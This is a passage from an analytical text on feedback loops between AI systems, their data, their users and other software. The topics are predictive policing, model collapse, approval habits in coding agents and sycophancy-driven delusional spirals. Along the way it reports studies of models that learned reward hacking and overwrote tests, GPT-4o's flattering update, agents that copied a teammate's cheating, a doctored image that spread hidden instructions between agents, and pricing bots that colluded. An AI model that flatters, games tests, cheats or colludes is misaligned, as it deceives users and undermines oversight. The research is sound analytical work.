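Hardt's result assumes that every video keeps appearing in the data, however rarely. Police patrols can break that assumption, because officers record few crimes in places they do not visit. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a city with one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn represents the police records and holds one ball per recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each day the police draw a ball, send the officer to the district matching its colour and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

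Suppose a police visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in neighborhood A and 11% of the time in neighborhood B. In proportion to those rates, B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. If patrols start out evenly split, B also supplies 52.4% of new records. But once B gets 52.4% of patrols, it supplies 54.8% of new records, because it has both more crime and more visits. B's share of new records continues to exceed its share of patrols, so allocating patrols by new records keeps shifting them toward B. Ensign and colleagues prove that the police eventually patrol only B.

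The drift toward B can be very slow. B's records grow roughly as the 1.1th power of A's, since 11/10 = 1.1. If both districts start with the same large number of records, A's must grow about 58-fold before B receives even 60% of patrols. A police force would probably have replaced its software by then. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more, or when the software discards old records so that each new one counts for more.

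Reports from residents weaken the loop because they do not depend on where the officer goes. In the same example, giving equal weight to these reports and officers' discoveries brings B's long-run share to 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. This assumes that residents of both districts report crime equally reliably.

Ensign and colleagues correct the data by discarding some of the records of crimes that officers discover. The chance of discarding a record equals its district's share of patrols. Suppose district A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols, district B gets 100, and each patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime. Officers record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The police then discard 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, which leaves 9 from each. The remaining records correctly show equal crime rates. The police can make this correction without changing the prediction software.

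### Evidence from Oakland, Baltimore and Los Angeles

To test the correction, Ensign and colleagues used data from Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for an earlier simulation. The two regions with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379. Estimates of drug use based on a public health survey implied that the region with 609 incidents should receive 56.7% of patrols. The uncorrected urn model ended up sending all patrols there, while the corrected model sent close to 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues also ran a version of PredPol, a commercial program that treats crimes like earthquakes that set off aftershocks nearby. With the correction, its allocations fluctuated around the right share, whereas without it they varied wildly from one simulated year to another.

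The starting records were real but the later crimes were simulated, so the test shows what the software would do with plausible data, not what happened in Oakland. Ensign and colleagues also acknowledge that the correction may fail if discovered and reported crimes don't track true crime rates.

A police force that gives up predictive software may still assign patrols using crime data that its earlier patrols influenced. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used 207,447 crime records from Baltimore to compare PredPol with ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where past crimes cluster. It simulated 300 days under eight settings, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents' reports counted. Both methods concentrated patrols over time. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes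 on average in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest gap in police share between Black and White neighbourhoods.

Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol's advantage might not last because its bias grew faster. In their detailed results, however, the gap in police share changed fastest under hot-spot maps based on the latest month of data in five of the eight settings. In some runs the feedback loop sent more police to White neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias depends on the city and its records.

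The best-known field evidence comes from a trial by the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers in three divisions received a map of 20 target areas from either an algorithm or a human analyst, with the source chosen at random. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of the people arrested on algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's target areas, but those areas also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower under the algorithm in the third (8.5%, against 14.9% under the analyst).

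The trial provides reasonable evidence about the immediate effect of replacing an analyst's map with an algorithm's, but little evidence about the feedback loop. The algorithm used burglaries and car thefts that the public had reported, so an extra arrest did not feed directly into the next map. Alternating the maps daily also gave both methods the same history, which would hide any bias that built up over months. Brantingham and colleagues caution that a system based on arrests could behave differently. Brantingham and Mohler also worked on the 2015 study that reported the trial's effect on crime, and several of that study's authors had a financial stake in PredPol, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*.

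A map of actors should have separate arrows from residents and patrol officers to the crime records, because the software determines where officers look but not who calls the police.

### Popular songs that stay popular

The urn also describes a simple recommender. Suppose an app holds two equally good songs and recommends each in proportion to its past plays, and every recommendation leads to a play. If both songs start with one play, every long-run split between them is equally likely, including 95 to 5. If both start with ten plays, a song's final share will fall between about 39% and 61% two times in three. Chance differences in early plays have a lasting effect on the split, and the play counts then look like evidence that one song is better.

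People produce a similar pattern without any AI system. In a 2006 experiment on an artificial music market, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let 14,341 visitors to a website download songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the songs. Others, split into eight groups, also saw how often earlier visitors in their own group had downloaded each song. Downloads were more unequal in the groups that saw the counts, and different songs became hits in different groups. Quality still affected success. The songs that did best among visitors who saw no counts rarely did badly in the other groups, and the worst rarely did well, but results for the rest varied widely.

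The experiment supports part of Hardt's argument, because a signal independent of popularity survived. But the counts still affected which middling songs succeeded. An app can strengthen the independent signal by recommending some songs at random and comparing how listeners respond to them, though some listeners will then hear songs they like less. The comparison also assumes that tastes stay the same, but recommendations may change tastes too.

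### Training on generated text

Language models learn from text that increasingly includes the output of earlier language models. Hardt treats this as another case of a stable signal mixed with a model's own influence. Let P* be the distribution of human-written text, P(t) the distribution that the model of round t produces, and λ the share of generated text in the next training set. Then

P(t+1) = (1 − λ) P* + λ P(t),

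and each round multiplies the gap between the model and human text by λ. If only 10% of the training data is human-written, λ is 0.9 and the gap halves in about seven rounds.

The human share can even shrink towards zero and the gap will still eventually disappear, as long as the shares add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum, and half of the original gap remains.

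In practice, models trained entirely on their own output get worse because they learn from finite samples. The formula leaves out this sampling error, so if λ is 1, it gives P(t+1) = P(t) and the model stays the same. For example, an expression might occur once in every 1,000 sentences of the training data. If a model simply copies the frequencies in that data, a sample of 1,000 sentences it generates has a 37% chance of missing the expression altogether. A model trained on that sample would never produce the expression, and neither would its successors.

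*Model collapse* begins when models trained on other models' output lose rare content. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before. Rare content disappeared and the text deteriorated over successive generations. The damage was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original human-written data in each round.

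Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They pointed out that developers usually keep old data. When they added each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing that data, the models did not collapse. They proved that, for a simple linear model, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new data replace old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-round value if the data accumulate.

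The two papers describe different practices, so their results are compatible. Collapse is a real danger for a developer that repeatedly trains only on newly generated text, but a much smaller one for a developer that keeps its human-written text. Hardt's calculations show a drawback to keeping everything, because old errors stay in the pool and the gap closes slowly. If human text makes up 10% of each addition to a growing pool, the gap shrinks roughly as t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. A developer whose early data were poor might therefore do better to discard the generated text from earlier rounds and keep only the human-written text.

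These formulas assume that the developer can obtain text from P*. That is harder when people write with a model's help or pick up its phrases, because their text is then partly shaped by the model too.

### Text about how AI systems behave

A model can affect later models through the text it generates, and also through articles people write about what it does. Later models train on those articles, and if a model learns from them that AI systems cheat, it may cheat more.

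*Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a 2025 paper by Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic, tests whether a model can pick up a behaviour from documents that discuss it. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. The researchers created one set of documents claiming that Anthropic's model Claude does this and another claiming that it does not. Neither set gave examples to copy. Models trained on the first set flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively and sometimes tried to overwrite tests. Further training of the kind developers use before release removed the most serious of these behaviours, but subtler effects could persist.

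In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Adding documents about badly behaved AI systems to the training data made the models choose harmful actions more often in test questions. Adding documents about well-behaved systems had a larger effect, cutting the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

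Both experiments support a causal link from text to behaviour, because the researchers controlled which documents each model was trained on. They are weaker evidence about the effect of ordinary news coverage, since the added documents were synthetic and far more concentrated than discussion of AI on the web. No experiment is needed to show that behaviour also influences text. Some accounts of the dismissal at Andon Market, for example, attributed it to the AI alone, and a model trained on them could learn that AI managers fire people on their own. Its developer cannot correct every article, but Tice and colleagues' result suggests that adding accurate descriptions of how AI systems should behave to the training data could offset some of the effect.

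## How users and AI systems change each other

Training data reach a model months after people produce them, but users and AI systems also change each other more quickly, while they work together. A programmer who has watched a coding agent complete fifty tasks may check the fifty-first less carefully, and a chatbot's reply depends on the opinion its user has just expressed. Both changes can affect the product itself, because developers adjust their systems to match what users approve of.

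### Trust that grows with use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In early 2026, users had to approve each action unless they switched to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

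More automatic approval suggests that users are paying less attention, while more interruptions suggest the opposite. Anthropic attributes both to experienced users supervising differently. Users who approve each command can refuse a bad one, so they seldom need to interrupt, whereas users who let the agent run have to interrupt to stop it.

That switch could account for the whole increase in interruptions, even if nobody became more watchful. As an invented example, suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when the agent runs freely. The overall rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5% if 20% of turns run freely, and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 21 = 9% if 40% do. The study shows that experienced users still step in, but not that they catch a larger share of the agent's mistakes. Many interruptions have little to do with danger. In 32% of them the user was supplying missing technical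 context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, and they may give it harder tasks. The longest turns are better evidence that trust grows. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose smoothly, whereas better models alone would probably have produced a jump at each release. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

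The agent also affects how much supervision it gets. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. A user who gets used to these questions may start to assume that all is well when the agent doesn't ask any. That is safe only if the agent asks at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not.

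### When approval becomes a habit

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which is more informative because it shows they were willing to refuse when a question seemed worth reading.

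To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an automatic check that uses a classifier to review each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

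Anthropic's figures also show how far the two kinds of review overlap.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 15% of the commands that the automatic check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so adding their refusals to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. Testers might catch more if the check handled routine commands and they saw a prompt only occasionally.

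Anthropic then made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from August 14, 2026, and in October it announced the same default for most other Claude apps. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had already written a rule that let some commands through without a prompt. In this feedback loop, frequent prompts taught users to click "yes", which made the prompts useless as a safeguard, and the developer removed them.

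The experiment's numbers may not apply to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a programmer whose customer database was at risk would probably read the prompts more carefully. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the drop from 17% to 5% could partly reflect differences between the testers who got through 50 prompts and those who didn't. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits when the agent can work longer without stopping.

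Data from real sessions suggest the same. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the difference may reflect the kinds of work each group was doing.

The result is still a warning for any map that shows a human approving each decision. The Dutch caseworkers might accept a benefits recommendation for a different reason, to avoid writing a justification, but the arrow labelled "human review" could represent just as weak a check. A deployer can test the review by occasionally planting an error and counting how many reviewers notice.

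### From a thumbs-up to an agreeable model

Users also influence what chatbots say. *Sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can develop without anyone intending it. Users give a thumbs-up to answers that please them, the developer turns these ratings into a reward, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The next version agrees more readily, and users then rate that version too.

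An update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, shows how users and AI systems change each other. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

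A small change in the weight given to user ratings can reverse which answer a model learns to give. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.2 more than a flattering one on the main training signal, while the flattering answer scores 0.5 more on user ratings. If ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, training favours flattery when 0.5*w* > 0.2(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above 2/7 (about 29%). Raising *w* from 25% to 30% would therefore switch the model from learning the honest answer to learning the flattering one.

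OpenAI's checks before release had the same bias as the training signal. The new version did well on standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

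The GPT-4o case is strong evidence that a model can get good ratings while behaving badly, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused the change in behaviour. The update also altered how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users who rate a reply straight away are rating how the advice felt, before they have found out whether it was any good.

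*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people prefer flattery that harms their judgement. In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute and an AI's response to it. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Both experiments randomly assigned people to a sycophantic AI, which readily took the user's side, or to one that did not. On a seven-point scale of how right they thought they were, people with the sycophantic AI rated themselves about two points higher in the first experiment and one point higher in the second. They were also 28% and 10% less willing, respectively, to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the sycophantic AI's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

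These results are stronger evidence than OpenAI's account for the first link in the loop, from agreeable answers to high ratings, because assignment was random. But they only cover what people said they would do, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. Everyone also used an AI, so the less agreeable version may have caused part of the difference by making people doubt themselves.

The feedback loop between users and the model works as long as training rewards approval and users approve of answers that agree with them, even if the model has no control incentive of the kind an influence diagram can reveal.

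### How flattery can mislead a careful reasoner

A second loop runs inside a single conversation. The user voices a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, and the user returns with a stronger version. Some users have ended up with wild beliefs this way. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.

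To see whether such cases could arise without poor reasoning, Chandra and colleagues modelled an "ideal Bayesian" user, who revises every belief exactly as probability theory requires. Suppose this user is wondering whether a vaccine is dangerous, and it is in fact safe. Each round has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion. A user who is 60% sure of danger says "dangerous" 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two facts, each either alarming or reassuring. Each fact is alarming with probability 0.6 if the vaccine is dangerous and 0.4 if it is safe.
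3. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply makes whatever claim best supports the user's opinion, true or not.
4. The user updates the belief, taking the reply to be impartial.

A user who starts with a 50% belief that the vaccine is dangerous has odds of 1 to 1. An alarming fact is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the vaccine is dangerous as if it is not, so the odds become 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A second alarming fact makes them 2.25 to 1, or 69%. The user passes 99% after hearing 12 more alarming facts than reassuring ones, since 1.5¹² is about 130.

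Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. The simulated users' only mistake was to assume that the chatbot chose its facts impartially. Very few became 99% sure of a false claim when the chatbot was impartial, but half did when it was always sycophantic, because the conversation amplified whichever opinion the user happened to voice first. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate significantly.

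Making the chatbot stick to the truth reduces the danger without removing it, because the chatbot can still choose *which* truths to report. If it always picks the fact that the user would prefer, a user who says "dangerous" hears something alarming unless both facts are reassuring, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. So 64% of the replies are alarming, although only 40% of the facts are. A user who says "safe" hears something reassuring 84% of the time. Let *p* be the user's belief that the vaccine is dangerous. Replies push that belief upwards on average when

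(0.64 − 0.36)*p* > (0.84 − 0.16)(1 − *p*),

or when *p* is above about 71%. Below that level the truth has the advantage. But three alarming facts in a row are enough to take a user from 50% to 77%, and from there true statements will tend to make the error worse.

Another reason warnings only partly help is that warned users in the model must work out how sycophantic the chatbot is while also learning about the vaccine. Constant flattery is easy to spot because the replies follow the user's opinions, and the danger declines once about 60% of replies are sycophantic. A chatbot that flatters less often is still somewhat informative, so the user is right to give its replies some weight, but an unlucky run of them can mislead. Warned users did worse with a chatbot that selected true facts than with one that invented them, probably because selection is harder to detect.

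The remaining risk to a fully informed user is small. If the user starts out 50% sure of a claim and has an accurate picture of how chatbots behave, probability theory shows that the chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most about 1 in 99, averaged over the kinds of chatbot the user might meet. The model's most alarming results therefore apply to people who believe the chatbot is impartial. Real users fall somewhere between these two groups. The accountant, for example, came to suspect the chatbot of flattery, but his beliefs kept spiralling.

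Beliefs in this model never fade, whereas people often calm down when they stop talking. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add a pull back towards the user's usual outlook. With *H* as the logarithm of the odds that the user gives to the delusional view, and no initial leaning either way, their equation reduces to

d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − 2*r* sinh *H*.

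Here *r* is the strength of the pull back, and *a* is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's love of flattery. The function sinh *H* is close to *H* when *H* is small and grows much faster when *H* is large. If *a* is below 2*r*, the belief returns to 50%. If *a* is above 2*r*, the belief settles either above or below 50%. With *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 1.5, it stays at about 83% or 17% until strong outside evidence shifts it. Because *a* is a product, halving the chatbot's tendency to echo has the same effect as halving the user's love of flattery.

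Nobody has fitted these equations to real users, so the threshold is a hypothesis. Ghosh and colleagues suggest a practical check in which a user starts several separate conversations about the same question, leans slightly in a different direction each time, and sees whether the chatbot gives evidence for a different side.

### A game with three numbers

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports an experiment in which real people behaved much as the theory predicts. The 557 participants tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. Most people first guess something like "numbers that go up by two", but the rule was simply that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated a guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After the first round, a version of GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences,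 under one of five sets of instructions.

| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random sequences that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised the participant | 11.8% | Not given here |
| Gave sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

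Seeing 8-10-12 could not show someone who had guessed "up by two" that they were wrong, but a sequence such as 2-8-14 would have. Without special instructions, the chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. The difference in confidence between its users and people who saw random sequences was 1.92 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

Every sequence fitted the true rule, so the harm came entirely from which sequences were shown, as with the truthful flatterer in the vaccine example. The chatbot that praised people but had no instructions about which sequences to show did no worse than the ordinary one. Praise and selective evidence may therefore need different remedies. *Characterizing the spiral*, an article on AI-associated delusions, notes that writers use "sycophancy" for several things, including validating a belief, elaborating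 on it, gushing and mirroring emotions.

The game was abstract and lasted about five minutes, and participants had no attachment to a theory about even numbers. More people dropped out before the final rating in the random group (16.1%) than in the confirming group (1.8%), which makes the comparison of confidence less secure, although the gap in confidence is too large for dropouts alone to explain easily. Chance could explain the difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting chatbots (*p* = 0.143).

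### Bias that passes from people to AI and back

Sycophancy reinforces what one user already thinks. An AI system can also pick up a slight bias from one group of people and pass on a stronger version to another. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this in three stages.

Fifty people glanced at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on these answers gave the answer "sad" 65% of the time. Then 50 new people did the task, first alone and then with the model's answer appearing after each of their own. Alone, they answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. With the model, their first answers averaged 56.3% "sad", a rise of 0.84 standard deviations, and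 reached 61.4% in the last block. They gave these first answers before seeing the model's answer for the same faces, so they had learned the bias and weren't just copying.

The model exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When nothing in the input indicates which answer is right, a model makes the fewest errors by always giving the more common one. Glickman and Sharot trained the model on random labels, 53% of them "sad", and it answered "sad" every time, but when they trained it on accurate labels with the same bias, it answered "sad" 53% of the time. A deployer that trains on inconsistent human decisions should therefore expect a small bias to grow, and can limit this by making the labels more reliable.

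New participants who saw other people's answers instead of the model's showed no significant increase in bias. Participants changed their minds in 11% of disagreements with a person, compared with 33% of disagreements with the AI. Those who thought the AI was a person learned less of its bias.

A further test used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. White men made up 85% of the pictures it produced of financial managers. After seeing some of these pictures, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no increase. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that in hiring experiments, people working with a moderately biased AI matched its racial preferences almost exactly. If an employer later trains a tool on those hiring decisions, the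 training data will contain that bias.

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but their experiment followed the bias only from people to a model and then to other people. They didn't train a second model on the last group's answers, so the evidence doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing or level off. In retraining theory, it levels off when each round adds less than the one before. They also don't establish how long the learned bias lasts.

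### Conversations that correct false beliefs

The same influence can improve people's judgement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots was heading right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, an effect of 0.32 standard deviations. A biased algorithm shifted their estimates by about two points, an effect of 0.28. People noticed the accurate algorithm's influence more than the biased one's, although the effects were similar in size, so users' reports are a poor way to find out whether a system is misleading them.

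AI can also weaken strongly held beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 people who believed a conspiracy theory explain their evidence for it to GPT-4 Turbo, which then argued against it over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. A control group that discussed an unrelated topic showed no comparable change.

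This doesn't contradict the research on sycophancy, because the researchers instructed the model to change people's minds. A chatbot that can find the best true fact for a user's belief can also find the best one against it. Which it does by default depends on its training and instructions, which the developer and deployer control.

Groups that mix people and AI systems may be healthier than groups of AI systems alone. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarised in mixed networks. Other people could have a similar effect on a spiralling user, since they bring evidence that the chatbot didn't select.

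### How common harmful spirals are

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had, by their own or their families' account, harmed them psychologically. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to go on much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship.

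The study describes what such spirals look like but can't show how often they happen, because many participants came from a support group, some had appeared in news stories, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. They also didn't compare these participants with ordinary users, so the 80% could be typical of chatbots in general. The link between affection and longer conversations could run in either direction, since people who are already absorbed may be more likely to express love.

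Broader searches find low rates. BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* reports that Danish researchers searched nearly 54,000 anonymised medical records. According to Moore and colleagues, a chatbot may have played a harmful role for 38 patients, or about one in 1,400 if each record belongs to a different patient. The true figure could be higher, because chatbot use may go unrecorded when psychiatrists don't ask about it, or lower, because a note that mentions a chatbot doesn't prove that the chatbot made the patient worse.

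Researchers quoted by Futurism found a severe potential for distorting a user's sense of reality in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The share of users affected depends on how these conversations are distributed. If the rate were exactly one in a thousand and every conversation carried the same risk, 39% of people who had 500 conversations a year would have at least one. If a few people account for most of these conversations, far fewer users are affected, but each of them has many more. The same research found that moderate or severe cases of this and related problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

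It is harder to establish what causes these cases than how common they are. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* asks whether chatbots drive people to psychosis or just catch the attention of people who were already ill. Slashdot reports that many researchers doubt AI could induce delusions in someone who wasn't already vulnerable, and the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre calls troubling cases rare in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. But existing illness doesn't rule out a role for the chatbot, and *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two combine. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and isolated people have fewer friends to contradict a chatbot.

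Dohnány and colleagues also simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of a language model played a user and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows how readily that model adapts to what it reads, but is weak evidence about human minds. A stronger test would follow people with similar psychiatric histories and different levels of chatbot use, and record who became ill and when. Until someone does that, a developer can't infer from a low average rate of illness that its product is safe for the users most at risk, and should look at those users' outcomes separately.

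## Interactions with other AI systems and automated software

Many of the actors around an AI system are also software. A shop's pricing program reacts to the prices that rival programs set, and a coding agent builds on code that other agents wrote. The questions used to map a clerk or a customer, such as what they perceive and what they can do, also apply to software, but the answers can change faster for software than for a person, and in thousands of places at once.

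### Speed, copies and updates

In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million because each kept changing its price in response to the other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) recalls the case as amusing and harmless. Very simple rules can produce this result. If one bot always charges 1% less than its rival and the rival always charges 30% more than the first bot, each round multiplies both prices by 0.99 × 1.3 = 1.287, so a $50 book passes $24 million after 52 rounds. Two shopkeepers would notice something odd within a few rounds, but bots that reprice every minute would reach that price in under an hour.

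Software is also easy to copy, and a few developers supply the models inside many agents, so agents built on the same model can fail together. Three independent reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will jointly miss 0.1%, but three copies that overlook the same errors will still miss 10%. The "CEO" agent at Anthropic's snack shop was closer to a copy than to an independent reviewer. An attacker can also exploit this uniformity. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation in which one doctored image made an agent follow hidden instructions and pass the image on. If the number of infected agents doubles each round, the attack reaches a million agents in 20 rounds.

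Copies of a model don't share every weakness, however. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) includes an experiment on coding agents in which a reviewer using the same model as the workers rejected 171 of 172 dishonest submissions. A deployer therefore has to test a reviewer on the particular error it is supposed to catch.

A third difference is that a developer can replace the model behind thousands of agents overnight, whereas a colleague's habits usually change slowly enough for others to notice. Replacing the model could change the agents' behavior a lot. When Vaid showed agents that a teammate had cheated successfully, nearly all those running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated too, while those running on Claude Opus 5.5 never did. A map should therefore list the model and version behind each automated actor, with a date. Hammond and colleagues suggest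 releasing updates gradually and using a variety of underlying models, so that one change doesn't reach everyone at once.

Tests of a single system can also miss errors that build up between systems. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and after each rewrite asked it ten factual questions about the original. It answered about 96% correctly at first and under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The average loss was about 6% per rewrite, which a developer who tested only one might accept.

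### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups of agents into three kinds, based on the agents' goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* happens when agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together. This can happen when they follow different conventions. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following US rules, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian ones. Together, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Either convention works if every driver follows it, so testing each model only with copies of itself would not have revealed the problem.

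*Conflict* happens when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have made at least one of them better off and none worse off. For example, suppose five agents fish a lake that starts with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave each month doubles by the next, up to 100 tonnes. Each agent can take 10 tonnes a month forever. If one takes 20, only 40 tonnes remain, and these grow to 80. If the others then try to take 20 each as well, they need 100 tonnes in total, so they exhaust the lake and the fishery collapses. In GovSim, a test with shared fish, pasture and pollution limits, even the most advanced of 15 language models prevented collapse only 54% of the time.

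*Collusion* is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, usually because it harms a third party. The standard example is sellers that keep prices high by answering every price cut with another. Whether an outcome counts as collusion depends on who is on the map. If the map includes only two sellers, avoiding a price war looks like a success because the map leaves out the customers who pay the higher prices.

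### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

A seller can usually gain by undercutting a rival, so high prices last only if undercutting costs the seller money later. Suppose two shops each earn 10 a week at a high price and 6 at the competitive price. A shop that undercuts earns 14 for one week. Its rival then cuts prices too, and both earn 6 for three weeks. The undercutter gains 4 in the first week and loses 4 in each of the next three. If a week's delay multiplies the value of profit by δ, undercutting pays only when δ + δ² + δ³ is less than 1, or δ is below about 0.54. More patient shops keep the high price, so high prices can be an equilibrium without any agreement.

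*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) examined whether programs could find such strategies by trial and error. The study simulated two firms that used *Q-learning*, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of estimates of the current and future profit from each price in each situation. A situation was the pair of prices the firms had charged in the previous period, so with 15 possible prices, each table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries.

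After each period, the program updates the entry for the situation it was in and the price it chose:

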